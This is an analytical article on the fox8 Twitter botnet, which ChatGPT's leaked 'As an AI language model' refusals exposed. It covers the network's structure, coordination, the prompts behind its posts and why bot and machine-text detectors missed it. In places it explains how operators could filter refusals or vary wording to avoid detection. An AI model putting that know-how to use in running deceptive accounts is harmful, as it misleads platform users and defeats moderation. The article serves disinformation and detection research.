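# The fox8 botnet and the X accounts exposed by leaked "As an AI language model" text

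## How ChatGPT's refusals exposed Twitter bots in April 2023

The fox8 botnet was a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites in early 2023, apparently with text from ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023), of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, found the network through posts that the accounts had published by accident, and described it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. One post began "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot browse Twitter" and said that the writer could not open particular tweets to reply to them. A reader could tell from this post alone that a program had written it, that somebody had asked the program to reply to other people's tweets through the account, and that nobody had checked the result before it was posted.

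In April 2023, people searched Twitter (renamed X that July) for ChatGPT's stock phrases and found many posts containing them. Researchers had warned for years that language models would make fake accounts more convincing, but their warnings were based mostly on predictions and laboratory experiments. Yang and Menczer describe the evidence of real use until then as "largely anecdotal". The leaked posts were direct evidence of it, though only from careless operators.

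### Bots, botnets and language models

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, at least in part. Many are harmless and openly labelled. For example, one Twitter bot posted every word of the English language, one each half hour, from 2007 to 2014. The problem is bots that pose as people, especially botnets. In social media research, a botnet is a group of social bots that one operator runs, rather than a network of hacked computers, as the word means in computer security.

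Before anyone connected them to ChatGPT, such groups could already be very large. Fortune (2023) reported in March on a pro-Trump network on Twitter that researchers believed might include hundreds of thousands of accounts. Each account had a name and a personal photo. Some wrote their own posts, often as replies to real users, while others reposted real users' posts. Twitter said that fake and spam accounts made up less than 5% of its daily active users.

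Bots generally could not write well. According to Yang and Menczer, traditional bots follow fixed instructions to post spam, follow other accounts or amplify a message, and cannot keep up a believable character or a natural conversation. Large language models (LLMs) largely remove that limit. An LLM is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to instructions, called prompts. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is built on an LLM and gained over 100 million users in two months. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to them. An operator could use the API to supply a whole botnet with new, fluent text for very little money and without much technical skill.

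### How a refusal reaches a timeline

To create a post, the operator's software picks an occasion, such as a tweet to answer or a web page to advertise, and sends the model a prompt. The model usually returns something usable, which the software publishes under the account's name. Occasionally a prompt calls for something the model was trained not to supply, so the model returns a refusal and the software publishes that instead.

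ChatGPT returned a refusal as a sentence or two of polite English, in the same place as the text the software would normally tweet. A broken connection would have produced an error code, which even a crude script can recognise, but a refusal in 2023 produced only text. The script therefore posted it unless the operator had added a step to inspect the text first. Yang and Menczer attribute the leaks to the lack of a suitable filter, and they point out that a simple check for a few known phrases before posting would be enough.

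The phrases are well known because the models repeat them so consistently, which is a result of how OpenAI trains them. After a model has learned from general text, OpenAI fine-tunes it on a narrower set of examples. Human reviewers rate possible replies according to written guidelines, one of which reads "do not complete requests for illegal content". This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fortune (2023) reported in February that ChatGPT was also meant to decline requests for hateful content. OpenAI gives the reviewers a few broad categories rather than a rule for every request, and the model generalises from their ratings to prompts that no reviewer has seen.

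Two unrelated prompts that both break ChatGPT's rules can produce nearly the same apology, which says that the writer is an AI language model and cannot comply. A spammer who asks for many different insults may get that apology many times. Anyone who has used ChatGPT knows which words to search for on Twitter to find posts that contain it.

Some of the leaked replies are policy refusals, while others came from requests that the model was unable to carry out. Among the fox8 posts, one reads "I cannot comply with this request as it violates OpenAI's Content Policy", and another "I cannot provide investment advice or predictions about stock prices". The model could have written something in both cases, but its training steered it away. In the case of the post about browsing Twitter, the model had no access to the site, so a change of policy would not have helped. Other replies of this type concern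 links that the model could not open or games that it could not play, and some contain requests for more information from the operator.

A policy refusal suggests what content the operator wanted, such as abuse or stock tips, while a reply about missing abilities mainly suggests a badly built prompt. The software may have passed along a link to a tweet instead of the tweet's text. In that case the request itself may have been innocent, although the account was still passing off a machine's replies as a person's.

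Yang and Menczer call any post of this kind "self-revealing", even if it isn't a refusal. In one fox8 tweet, the model produced the cheerful text requested, but the text also identified it as an AI language model.

### The network of 59,645 accounts

In April 2023, an online researcher using the pseudonym Conspirador Norteño (@conspirator0 on Twitter) described the first large case, a spam network whose accounts had published the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*, an article in Vice's technology section, Motherboard, reported the finding. The accounts he flagged had few followers and few tweets. He said the network had at least 59,645 accounts, most of them created between 2010 and 2016.

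The accounts were at least six years older than ChatGPT, so nobody had created them with it in mind. Conspirador Norteño also noticed that some had old tweets on unrelated subjects, then nothing for several years, and then the recent spam. He took this as a sign that someone had hijacked or bought them. That seems the most natural explanation, since people who return to an account after years away don't usually join thousands of others in posting the same sort of material. It covers only the accounts with such a gap, and he didn't extend it to the rest.

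He also reported that all the network's recent tweets had been posted through the Twitter Web App, the browser version of the site. Tweets posted through Twitter's API would normally have carried the name of the application that sent them. The operator may have automated a browser, or people may have pasted in ChatGPT's replies by hand, but either way the replies were posted unedited and possibly unread.

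The figure of 59,645 is a minimum estimate of how many accounts belonged to the network, not a count of accounts that published a refusal. Vice gives no such count. A refusal appears only when a prompt goes wrong, but the accounts that leak one can lead a researcher to others with the same age, habits and subjects, whose own posts may never have looked suspicious.

The estimate comes from a single researcher, and Vice did not recount the network. Motherboard's reporters independently found several accounts that fitted the description, all of which Twitter had recently suspended. The accounts had low follower counts and creation dates from 2010 to 2016, and they tended to have tweeted about Southeast Asian politics, cryptocurrency and the ChatGPT error message. They are good evidence for the pattern but only weak evidence for the estimated number of accounts.

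### The searches of April 2023

The software developer Simon Willison also searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model", and on 17 April he linked to the live results in a short blog post. Willison (2023) wrote in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"* that the search brought up "hundreds of bot accounts" clearly driven by GPT models. He got this impression from scrolling through the results and did not count the accounts. He too thought the operators were asking for content that occasionally ran into the rules trained into OpenAI's models. He also regretted that Twitter no longer had an affordable search API, which somebody could have used to study which accounts were involved, what they tweeted about, and whom they followed and retweeted.

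Yang and Menczer did a similar study, with a systematic search for the same phrase that ran up to 23 April. In their acknowledgements, they credit the idea of the search to two Twitter users, @conspirator0 and John Scott-Railton (@jsrailton), a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats to civil society. It is unclear from the acknowledgements who thought of it first.

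In April, the analyst McKenzie Sadeghi and a colleague at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, also noticed that many tweets contained error messages they recognised from ChatGPT. They searched for the phrases elsewhere, including on Google, and found hundreds of websites that presented themselves as news outlets and had published the same messages. In a report that the Anchorage Daily News carried the following January, Sadeghi said this happens because sites with little or no human oversight publish the text before anyone has seen it.

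On 21 April, a tweet about the results of searching Amazon for the phrase received thousands of likes. The television network CNBC found it in reviews of products including car batteries, children's textbooks and baby car seat mirrors. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Amazon Reviews Are Beginning to Spread* quotes a review of maternity shorts in which the writer regrets not having a body. Motherboard found a review of a waist trimmer, dated 13 April, that began "as an AI language model, I can definitely write a positive product review". ChatGPT had agreed to the request instead of refusing it, and somebody had copied the whole reply, including the part addressed to them. An account that reviewed a gaming accessory in similar language had posted five reviews on the same day. Amazon told Vice that it had "zero tolerance" for fake reviews and suspends, bans or sues those responsible.

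The leaks continued for months. By January 2024, they had appeared in eBay listings, on Amazon products with a ChatGPT apology in place of a name, and in a post on the blogging site Medium that opened with a refusal to write promotional content.

### Why a match proves little by itself

The phrase was famous, which made it easy to search for but also meant that many results came from people rather than bots. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* traces the joke to 22 February 2023, when a Twitter user posted a cartoon of ChatGPT as a monster behind a smiling mask, with the disclaimer as its caption. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, reposted the picture the same day and got over 71,700 likes within a day. By the time anyone was looking for spam, the phrase had been a running joke for weeks. When Motherboard searched Twitter for "I cannot generate inappropriate content", many of the results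 were memes.

Some of the accounts that posted genuine model refusals did not hide that they were bots, so the refusals exposed no deception. @ReplyGPT was a popular bot that answered users' requests and posted the standard apology when it could not fulfil one. Bots like this are older than ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer mention a 2021 dataset of 23 Twitter accounts whose own descriptions said that algorithms wrote their tweets, in some cases GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

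On Amazon, the search matched at least one review that deceived nobody. Motherboard found a book review whose poster said openly that they had asked an AI to review "my book" and did not agree with all of the answer. Matches can also be forged, since anyone can type out an error message. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) describes a fake one that went viral on X.

Vice acknowledged that people might have written some of what it found as a joke, but argued that the phrases were by then so common online that spammers must be using ChatGPT extensively. That may well be true, but the argument is weak because a popular joke would also make the phrases common. Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 accounts from their own search by hand and found that 76 were probably people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output.

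They thought the other 24 were probably bots but could not be certain from reading the tweets. A more convincing case needs evidence besides the phrase. Conspirador Norteño cited clustered creation dates and years without posts, and Motherboard cited a strange mixture of topics. Someone joking about ChatGPT has no reason to share any of these traits with thousands of other accounts.

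## The fox8 botnet and how it worked

Yang and Menczer still had research access to Twitter's archive, so unlike Willison, they could collect the matching tweets in bulk and study the accounts behind them. Their search for "as an ai language model" covered tweets from 1 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to 23 April 2023. It returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

Most of these accounts probably belonged to people, as 76 of the 100 in the hand-checked sample did. But during that check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. They then extracted all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these three websites and named the group after fox8.news, which has no connection with fox8.com, the site of a genuine news outlet.

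Many people tweeted the phrase as a joke, but few of them would also have come across an obscure cryptocurrency site by chance, so the 1,140 accounts probably include very few innocent users.

### Why 1,140 is a minimum

The same method left out part of the network, because it missed accounts that had the same operator and links but never posted or retweeted the phrase. Yang and Menczer compared fox8 with the 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase but did not belong to the botnet. Subtracting those from the 9,112 accounts in the search results leaves exactly 1,140, the size of fox8. Every fox8 account therefore came from the search results and had posted the phrase, or at least retweeted a post containing it.

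Nobody knows how many accounts in the network never posted a self-revealing tweet, but such tweets were rare. The fox8 accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 of them, just over one per account, while each account had tweeted about 150 times on average. Most of the accounts were probably identified from a single mistake. If the mistakes were roughly random, many other accounts in the network would never have made one. A search of Twitter for all accounts linking to the three websites might have found them, but Yang and Menczer do not report one.

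The search results probably included other botnets whose operators had also failed to filter out the leaked text. If the hand-checked sample of 100 was typical, about 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, nearly twice as many as fox8 contained, though a sample that small allows only a rough estimate.

### Profiles and followers

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each fox8 account, along with lists of its followers and the accounts it followed. On average, a fox8 account had 74.0 followers, followed 140.4 accounts and had posted 149.6 tweets. These averages cover only accounts that leaked "As an AI language model" text. Accounts that tweeted more had more chances to leak it, so the undetected accounts may have tweeted less.

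Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, though some were created in 2023. An account that tweeted only 150 times in seven years was idle for most of that time. The operator may have hijacked or bought the old accounts, as Conspirador Norteño suspected had happened in the network of 59,645 accounts, but Yang and Menczer do not say how the operator got them or connect the two networks.

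The profiles looked complete. They had human names, background images and descriptions, according to *Kai-Cheng Yang*, Zuckerman's (2023) notes on a talk Yang gave at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in November 2023. The descriptions commonly mentioned cryptocurrencies and blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Many accounts also occasionally posted selfies, which made them look as if real people ran them. Yang and Menczer found that the operator had taken these photos from Instagram and other sites.

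The accounts also followed each other. On average, each had 13.7 followers from within fox8 and followed 13.4 other fox8 accounts. These averages have to be close because every follow within the group adds one to both totals. The similarity between accounts is better evidence of design. The standard deviation of the number of followers from within the group was only 5.2, so most accounts had between 8 and 19. In ordinary Twitter communities, most people have few followers and a handful have a great many, but no fox8 account had far more followers within the group than the rest. Each account followed about 1% of the others, so Zuckerman's notes overstate the connections when they describe a network in which "everyone follows one another".

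Operators had used this tactic before ChatGPT. *Social Bots*, a research review by Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), cites several earlier studies of bots that formed dense networks to raise each other's popularity figures and spread each other's messages. Fox8 added the ability to hold something like a conversation within the network.

### Replies and the mix of tweets

Replies and retweets between the accounts could have been innocent, since people with a shared interest talk to each other. Yang and Menczer tested this with the 7,972 comparison accounts, most of whose owners had at least discussed AI. A random sample of Twitter users would not have worked, because its members would hardly ever have interacted. For any two fox8 accounts, there was a 0.2% chance that the first had replied to the second. In the comparison group the chance was 0.016%, about a twelfth of that. Retweets followed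 a similar pattern.

The twelvefold gap overstates the difference between individual accounts. The comparison group was seven times the size of fox8, but accounts don't reply to more people in proportion to the size of their group. On average, the percentages amount to replies to two or three other fox8 accounts for each bot, and to a little over one other member for each account in the comparison group. Replies between the two groups were extremely rare, even though both contained accounts that had posted the same phrase, and this is stronger evidence of a closed circle. The bots did follow, like, retweet and reply to some accounts outside the network, mostly ones concerned with cryptocurrency.

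To study what kinds of tweets the bots posted, Yang and Menczer used a different comparison group of 1,140 human accounts. They took 285 at random from each of four datasets in which people had labelled the accounts. The tweets in those datasets were years older than ChatGPT, so it could not have written them. The Observatory on Social Media's *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023) contains recent tweets from the bots and these human accounts, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) still uses it to test detection software.

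On average, 25.6% of a bot's tweets were original, 36.1% were replies and 38.4% were retweets or quotes. The human accounts varied far more. Some people almost only retweet, for example, and others almost only post. The bots clustered around a balanced mix, which led Yang and Menczer to speculate that a single probabilistic model controlled them all. Under such a model, every account would have the same probabilities of posting, replying and retweeting.

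The paper's figures don't fit a simple version of this idea well. If every account had posted about 150 tweets with the same fixed odds of each being a reply, an account's share of replies would typically have been within about four percentage points of the average. The actual standard deviation was 21.3 points. Old tweets by previous owners and accounts that had tweeted only a few times could explain some of the extra variation. The operator may also have given different accounts different odds. The bots behaved more uniformly than people, but the proposed mechanism is a guess.

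### The three websites

Two of the three domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third on 9 February, with the owner's identity hidden in the registration records. The sites had therefore been promoted for less than eleven weeks when the search period ended. All three domains led to the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and the sites appeared to use the same design template. They looked like normal news outlets but gave no details of their editors. All their articles came from established publications such as Vox and Forbes. Pop-up messages urged visitors to install suspicious software.

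On average, only about 3% of a bot's tweets linked to one of these sites, or four or five tweets out of 150 for a typical account. The rest may have made the accounts look like people interested in cryptocurrency, or promoted other things. Most of the bots' ten most common hashtags concerned cryptocurrency or blockchains, as did most of the ten outside accounts they replied to or retweeted most. One of those accounts was @GlobalEconNews, the official account of globaleconomics.news. Fox8 bots filled the lists of accounts that had replied to, retweeted or liked its tweets.

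The text of a tweet often had little to do with the article it linked to, and was sometimes a refusal. Yang and Menczer infer that the operator had ChatGPT write comments for the links without much care for whether they fitted.

### What the leaked tweets reveal about the prompts

Yang and Menczer sorted the 1,205 self-revealing tweets by hand, according to what had apparently prompted them.

| Type of tweet | Number | Share |
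|---|---|---|
| Refusal to write harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% |
| Reply about something the model could not do | 148 | 12.3% |
| Refusal of other forbidden content, such as financial advice or political views | 49 | 4.1% |
| Positive content that mentioned being an AI | 23 | 2.0% |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% |

The table covers only prompts that produced a self-revealing answer, so it probably overstates how often the operator asked for abuse. ChatGPT was far more likely to refuse a request for an insult than a request for a cheerful comment on Bitcoin. As a hypothetical example, suppose the operator sent 10,000 prompts, of which 500 asked for something abusive, and ChatGPT refused two in five of those, producing 200 self-revealing answers. If one in 200 of the other 9,500 prompts also produced self-revealing answers, that would add about 48 more. Abusive requests would then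 account for 81% of the leaks but only 5% of the prompts. Yang and Menczer warn of this selection bias and conclude only that the operator used a variety of prompts, some of which asked for negative comments.

The refusals are also weak evidence about what the bots published. Yang and Menczer write in their abstract that the ChatGPT text "spreads harmful comments", but a refusal shows that a request for such a comment failed. Other abusive requests may have succeeded, but the number can't be determined from the 980 refusals. Some of the refused prompts may not have been requests for abuse. If the software pasted an offensive tweet into a prompt and asked for a reply, ChatGPT might have refused because of the tweet.

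Many of the 148 replies about missing abilities appeared in answers to other accounts. Yang and Menczer take this as a sign that the operator was using ChatGPT to let the bots converse, and they found cases of two fox8 bots chatting with each other.

### ChatGPT, the operator and the purpose

Hundreds of linked accounts posted refusals, so a language model almost certainly wrote at least some of the tweets. The model was probably ChatGPT, since some of the refusals named OpenAI and its content policy. Yang and Menczer write that the botnet "appears to" use ChatGPT, and they do not guarantee that a model wrote everything the bots posted.

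"Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet" also refers to a single operator, whom it does not name. The shared links and evenly spread follows are hard to explain without central control of the accounts, and the registration dates and common IP address suggest that the websites had one owner. But the accounts and websites may have been run by different people, since the websites' owner could have paid someone with a thousand bots to promote them. The bots' attention to @GlobalEconNews would look the same whether its owner controlled the bots or had hired them.

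The botnet's exact purpose is unclear. The bots promoted cryptocurrency content and three dubious websites. According to Zuckerman's notes, this was "probably to manipulate cryptocurrency markets", but Yang and Menczer's study contains no evidence about prices. The pop-ups could mean the real aim was to get software onto visitors' computers. The study does not establish what that software did, how many people visited the sites or whether anyone lost money.

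The botnet shows little sign of a political campaign. Political views appear only as one example within the 49 refusals of other forbidden content, and the most common hashtags and the outside accounts the botnet favoured were mainly about cryptocurrency.

### The press response and the dispute over reach

Much of the coverage in August 2023 was about what a network like fox8 might do in politics. *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT* (Hendrix, 2023) opened with the risk of election manipulation and ended with the 2024 elections, although it correctly described the accounts as promoting cryptocurrency. It also presented the single probabilistic model as a finding, when the researchers had only speculated about it.

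Protos' *X users manipulated by ChatGPT bots to visit malicious crypto sites* focused more on the websites and put the number of accounts at "at least 1,140". It quoted Micah Musser, who has studied the potential for AI-driven disinformation, calling the network "the low-hanging fruit". Musser thought it very likely that for every campaign found, there were many others doing more sophisticated things. Yang and Menczer made the same point when they called fox8 the tip of the iceberg. This is a reasonable guess, but the number of undiscovered campaigns can't be estimated from fox8 alone. Yang and Menczer's observatory listed further coverage in Wired, Business Insider, the New York Post and Mashable, and noted that copies of the articles, probably summarised by ChatGPT, had already appeared on plagiarised news websites.

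Protos also quoted Menczer as saying the botnet "tricks both the platform and the users". Menczer went further in a February 2026 essay for The Conversation, republished as Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026). According to the essay, the bots' fake conversations and retweets tricked X's recommendation algorithm into showing their posts to more people, and the bots "accumulated significant numbers of followers and influence".

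The published figures do not support that description. The bots had an average of only 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots. With a standard deviation of 36.7, no more than about 1% of the bots, or 11 accounts, could have had over 450 followers. The followers from outside the group add up to nearly 69,000, but that total counts a person who followed ten bots ten times, and it may include fox8 bots that were not identified because they never posted the leaked text.

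Follower counts are also an imperfect measure of reach, because a recommendation algorithm can show a post to people who do not follow its author. To show that this happened, Menczer would need data on how many people saw the tweets, and neither the essay nor the 2023 study includes any. The bots clearly behaved as if to get the algorithm to promote their tweets, but it is unknown whether this worked. The accounts could also have gained followers after the data collection in spring 2023, but the essay gives no later count.

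The journal version, which Yang and Menczer published in the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* on 29 May 2024, has the same abstract and total of 1,140 accounts as the 2023 preprint. It is unclear what happened to those accounts. Yang and Menczer do not report whether Twitter suspended them, and neither do Hendrix, Protos or Menczer in his essay. Outside researchers could not easily check, because the company had ended free access to its API. Yang and colleagues report that many projects that relied on Twitter data, including studies of social bots, were suspended or cancelled as a result.

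## Why detection software missed the fox8 accounts

Yang and Menczer found fox8 only because its accounts had posted ChatGPT's stock phrases by mistake. To see whether software could have found the accounts without that help, they tried three tools. Botometer looks for automated accounts, while GPTZero and an OpenAI classifier look for machine-written text. None of them worked when used as intended.

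### Botometer

Botometer, a Twitter bot detector from the Observatory on Social Media, scores accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. *Botometer 101* (2022) describes it as a supervised classifier, meaning its developers trained it on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. A high score means that an account resembles the labelled bots.

Yang and Menczer counted any account that scored above 2.5 on Botometer as a bot. Recall, the share of bots that a tool catches, was nearly zero for both the overall score and the separate scores for particular kinds of bot.

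Yang and Menczer were not surprised that Botometer missed the fox8 accounts, since its developers had trained this version before ChatGPT's release and the accounts behaved much like people. Some of the training data was also very old. According to Gallwitz and Kreil's *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), the largest group of bots in the 2019 training data was spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. A fox8 account looked odd mainly when seen next to the other 1,139, but Botometer scores accounts one at a time. Yang and Menczer write that even human experts could not easily identify a fox8 bot on its own.

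### GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier

Machine-text detectors score only the text, not the account that posted it. GPTZero estimates the probability that a language model wrote a document, and does the same for each sentence. It needs at least 250 characters, more than most tweets contain, so Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one document. They first removed retweets, which other accounts had written, along with links, the usernames at the start of replies and anything not in English.

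GPTZero's documentation suggested treating text that scored above 0.65 as machine-written. All the scores were close to zero, even for tweets containing phrases like "As an AI language model", which a human reader could have identified from a single sentence.

OpenAI released its classifier, itself a language model, on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained it on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a model. The classifier gave each text a score from 0 to 100, and the website described a text as "possibly" AI-generated only if it scored above 90. OpenAI chose a high threshold to avoid wrongly accusing people. In the company's own test on difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI also warned that it was "very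 unreliable" on texts shorter than 1,000 characters.

The website refused texts below a minimum length, so Yang and Menczer again combined each account's tweets. Most of the combined texts scored near zero. The researchers suspect that combining tweets from different occasions misled the classifier.

The researchers found that the undocumented API behind OpenAI's classifier website accepted text of any length, so they used it to score each tweet separately. The self-revealing tweets typically scored very high, while the other tweets had scores across the whole range. It is hard to tell how much of that spread came from classifier errors, because nobody knows which of the other tweets ChatGPT wrote.

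### Averaging an account's scores

A score that is unreliable for one tweet can still be useful over many, since random errors partly cancel out. Yang and Menczer therefore averaged the OpenAI scores of each account's tweets in the fox8-23 dataset, which is half bots and half humans. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. Flagging every account with an average above 52.7 worked best, with an F1 score of 0.84.

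F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score. The 0.84 is slightly inflated because Yang and Menczer chose the threshold on the same accounts they used to calculate the score.

The F1 score also doesn't show how many humans the method flagged. The bots' averages had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 9.7 for the humans'. If both groups roughly followed a bell curve, a threshold of 52.7 would catch about 97% of the bots but also flag about 34% of the humans. Those rates would also produce an F1 of 0.84, so the method may have caught most fox8 bots while wrongly flagging many humans.

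### The field test

Yang and Menczer next tried the method on 4,000 ordinary Twitter accounts from a random sample of tweets posted between 8 and 14 May 2023. Of these accounts, 3,870 were still accessible on 17 May, and 1,986 had at least one recent tweet in English that was not a retweet. The method flagged 815 of the 1,986, or 41%.

The researchers checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, reading profiles and timelines, looking at who followed whom and searching for signs of coordination. Only a few seemed suspicious, and even for those they could not say that a language model had written the tweets.

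Many of the accounts wrongly flagged had only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, so a person whose only usable tweet was "amen" scored higher than the average fox8 bot. The 1,269 accounts with at least four usable tweets averaged about the same score as the humans in fox8-23.

However, the hand check may have missed bots like those in fox8. If the random accounts' scores were spread like those of the humans in fox8-23, the lowest score in the top 250 would have been around 60, and about four in five fox8 bots scored below that. The check shows that the highest scores were mostly wrong, but not how many of the other 565 flagged accounts were bots.

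LLM-run bots were probably rare on Twitter, as Yang and Menczer believed. The share of accounts that are bots, called the base rate, has a large effect on a detector's precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. A hypothetical detector that catches 84% of bots and wrongly flags 16% of humans would have a precision and F1 of 0.84 on a dataset that is half bots, as fox8-23 is. If only 100 of 10,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 84 bots and 1,584 humans, so its precision would be about 5%.

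If the detection software flagged 41% of all accounts, as in the field test, and still caught 84 bots, its precision would fall to about 2%, or one bot in every 50 flagged accounts.

### Coordination as a clue

In their abstract, Yang and Menczer conclude more hopefully that the accounts "can be detected through their coordination patterns". Detecting coordination means comparing accounts with each other instead of with a typical bot. Researchers record what each account does, such as which links and hashtags it posts, whom it retweets and when. They then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is and group the accounts that are unusually alike. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of Telegram, describes one such method, which searches for groups of pages that post the same links within a short time of each other. Replies and retweets within a group can provide a further signal.

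This approach is appealing for detecting LLM-run networks. A language model can word the same message differently for every account, but if the operator wants traffic for three websites, the accounts still have to link to them.

However, Yang and Menczer did not run a coordination detector. They based their argument on their earlier findings that the bots shared links and hashtags and interacted with each other. The shared links are weak evidence because the researchers had used those links to select the 1,140 accounts. The dense follows and replies are better evidence because they played no part in the selection. Still, a proper test would have mixed the fox8 accounts with many others and counted how many fox8 accounts the software found and how many innocent groups it flagged.

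Innocent groups make coordinated accounts harder to detect. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users often converge on similar behaviour without any plan. For example, fans may post the same hashtag during a match. Yang and Menczer warn that coordination methods can be very precise in particular cases but tend not to carry over to others, partly because each study defines similarity differently.

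The same problem affects software that learns from known influence campaigns. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tested detectors that used the text of posts, how they spread, or both. The detectors' average F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 when they were trained and tested on the same campaign operator, but 0.52 to 0.55 when they were tested on a different one. A coordination detector that had found fox8 might therefore have needed different settings for the next botnet.

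### The dispute over bot detection

Botometer was controversial before it missed fox8, mainly for flagging too many accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil reported that in April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots, using the same threshold of 2.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added those accounts to the training data, labeled as human.

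Their main evidence came from accounts that Botometer had flagged in real studies. They checked 109 flagged followers of German political parties and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, much like the "amen" accounts in the fox8 field test. They also checked 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless. One of the five belonged to a hospital doctor with 11 followers who used a scheduling service.

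Gallwitz and Kreil also objected to the common practice of running Botometer on a set of accounts and reporting the flagged share as the share of bots. This method is circular because its result depends on an assumption about how common bots are. The standard score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and researchers who keep the threshold at 2.5 accept that assumption. Changing the threshold can produce almost any answer.

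They concluded that nobody had yet produced a credible example of a malicious social bot, meaning an account that poses as a person to manipulate public opinion. Fox8 came to light the following year. Its accounts posed as people but mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so it only partly answers the challenge. Botometer's own developers found the botnet without using Botometer.

Cresci, Yang, Menczer and colleagues (2023) replied to the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Yang and Menczer both worked on Botometer, so they were partly defending their own tool. The group argues that politicians' accounts, which social media teams often run, are poor evidence about ordinary users. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of shifting definitions, for example by labelling accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, and object that a study of one detector can't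 show that a whole field is "fundamentally flawed".

The last objection is fair, since coordination methods work differently from Botometer. Accepting the complaint about definitions could change the labels of some accounts, but it is unlikely to reclassify most of the 116 as bots. Cresci and colleagues also concede that supervised detectors often fail on new kinds of bots and that much of the training data is out of date, and they recommend checking a sample of results by hand.

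A second criticism concerns the datasets. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that very simple rules could separate bots from humans in most of the public collections. In one popular dataset, a single yes-or-no test classified accounts correctly 98% of the time. The dataset's human accounts had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because they came from a project on natural disasters. A classifier trained on such data may learn how researchers collected the accounts instead of how bots behave. Hays and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on one dataset did badly on others.

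Cresci and colleagues say that it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector, and that earlier work had already reported the weakness. Neither objection makes a high score on a single dataset more trustworthy.

### Newer detectors and the fox8-23 dataset

The warning applies to fox8-23 itself, because all its bots come from one botnet and the humans' tweets are years older. A program could tell the two groups apart by the tweets' age or subject matter without learning anything general about LLM-run accounts.

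*TRACE-Bot* combines profile data, activity patterns and machine-text scores, and it classified 98.46% of the 456 fox8-23 test accounts correctly, making about seven mistakes. Its accuracy was still 98.46% with only the profile data, and 82% with only the text data. The profiles include creation dates and settings, which could easily reflect when and how researchers gathered each group. The test also used fox8 bots for both training and checking, so it measures how well the program recognises more of the same botnet.

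Results are more mixed on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated LLM-run accounts introduced in *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Several older methods compared in *TRACE-Bot* did little better than guessing on it, including one that had scored 93% on fox8-23. TRACE-Bot reached 97.5%, but profiles alone reached 99%. In a simulation, the researchers' software makes up the profiles, so this result may reflect the simulation more than real bots.

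In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, including Menczer, trained text classifiers on pairs of real and imitation messages and used fox8-23 only as a test. To create the pairs, they had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They gave the models a description of each person and sometimes examples of that person's replies in similar discussions. This produced over 260,000 pairs in 17 languages.

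AUC measures the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. On single fox8-23 tweets, detectors that need no training had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59, and the best new classifier reached 0.72. Some of the bots' tweets may not be machine-written, which would lower any detector's score.

The classifiers did much better on whole accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's messages, as Yang and Menczer had done with OpenAI's classifier, and the best AUC rose to 0.989. Twenty messages per account were enough for about 0.97. The self-revealing tweets were too rare to explain much of this. They are a bigger concern for methods that look for such phrases directly. *POLAR* (2026), for example, uses fox8-23 to check whether its software can distinguish phrases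 like "as an AI" from casual expressions like "lol". Nearly every fox8 account is in the dataset because it posted such a phrase, so this tests the software rather than bot detection, and *POLAR* presents it only as a sanity check.

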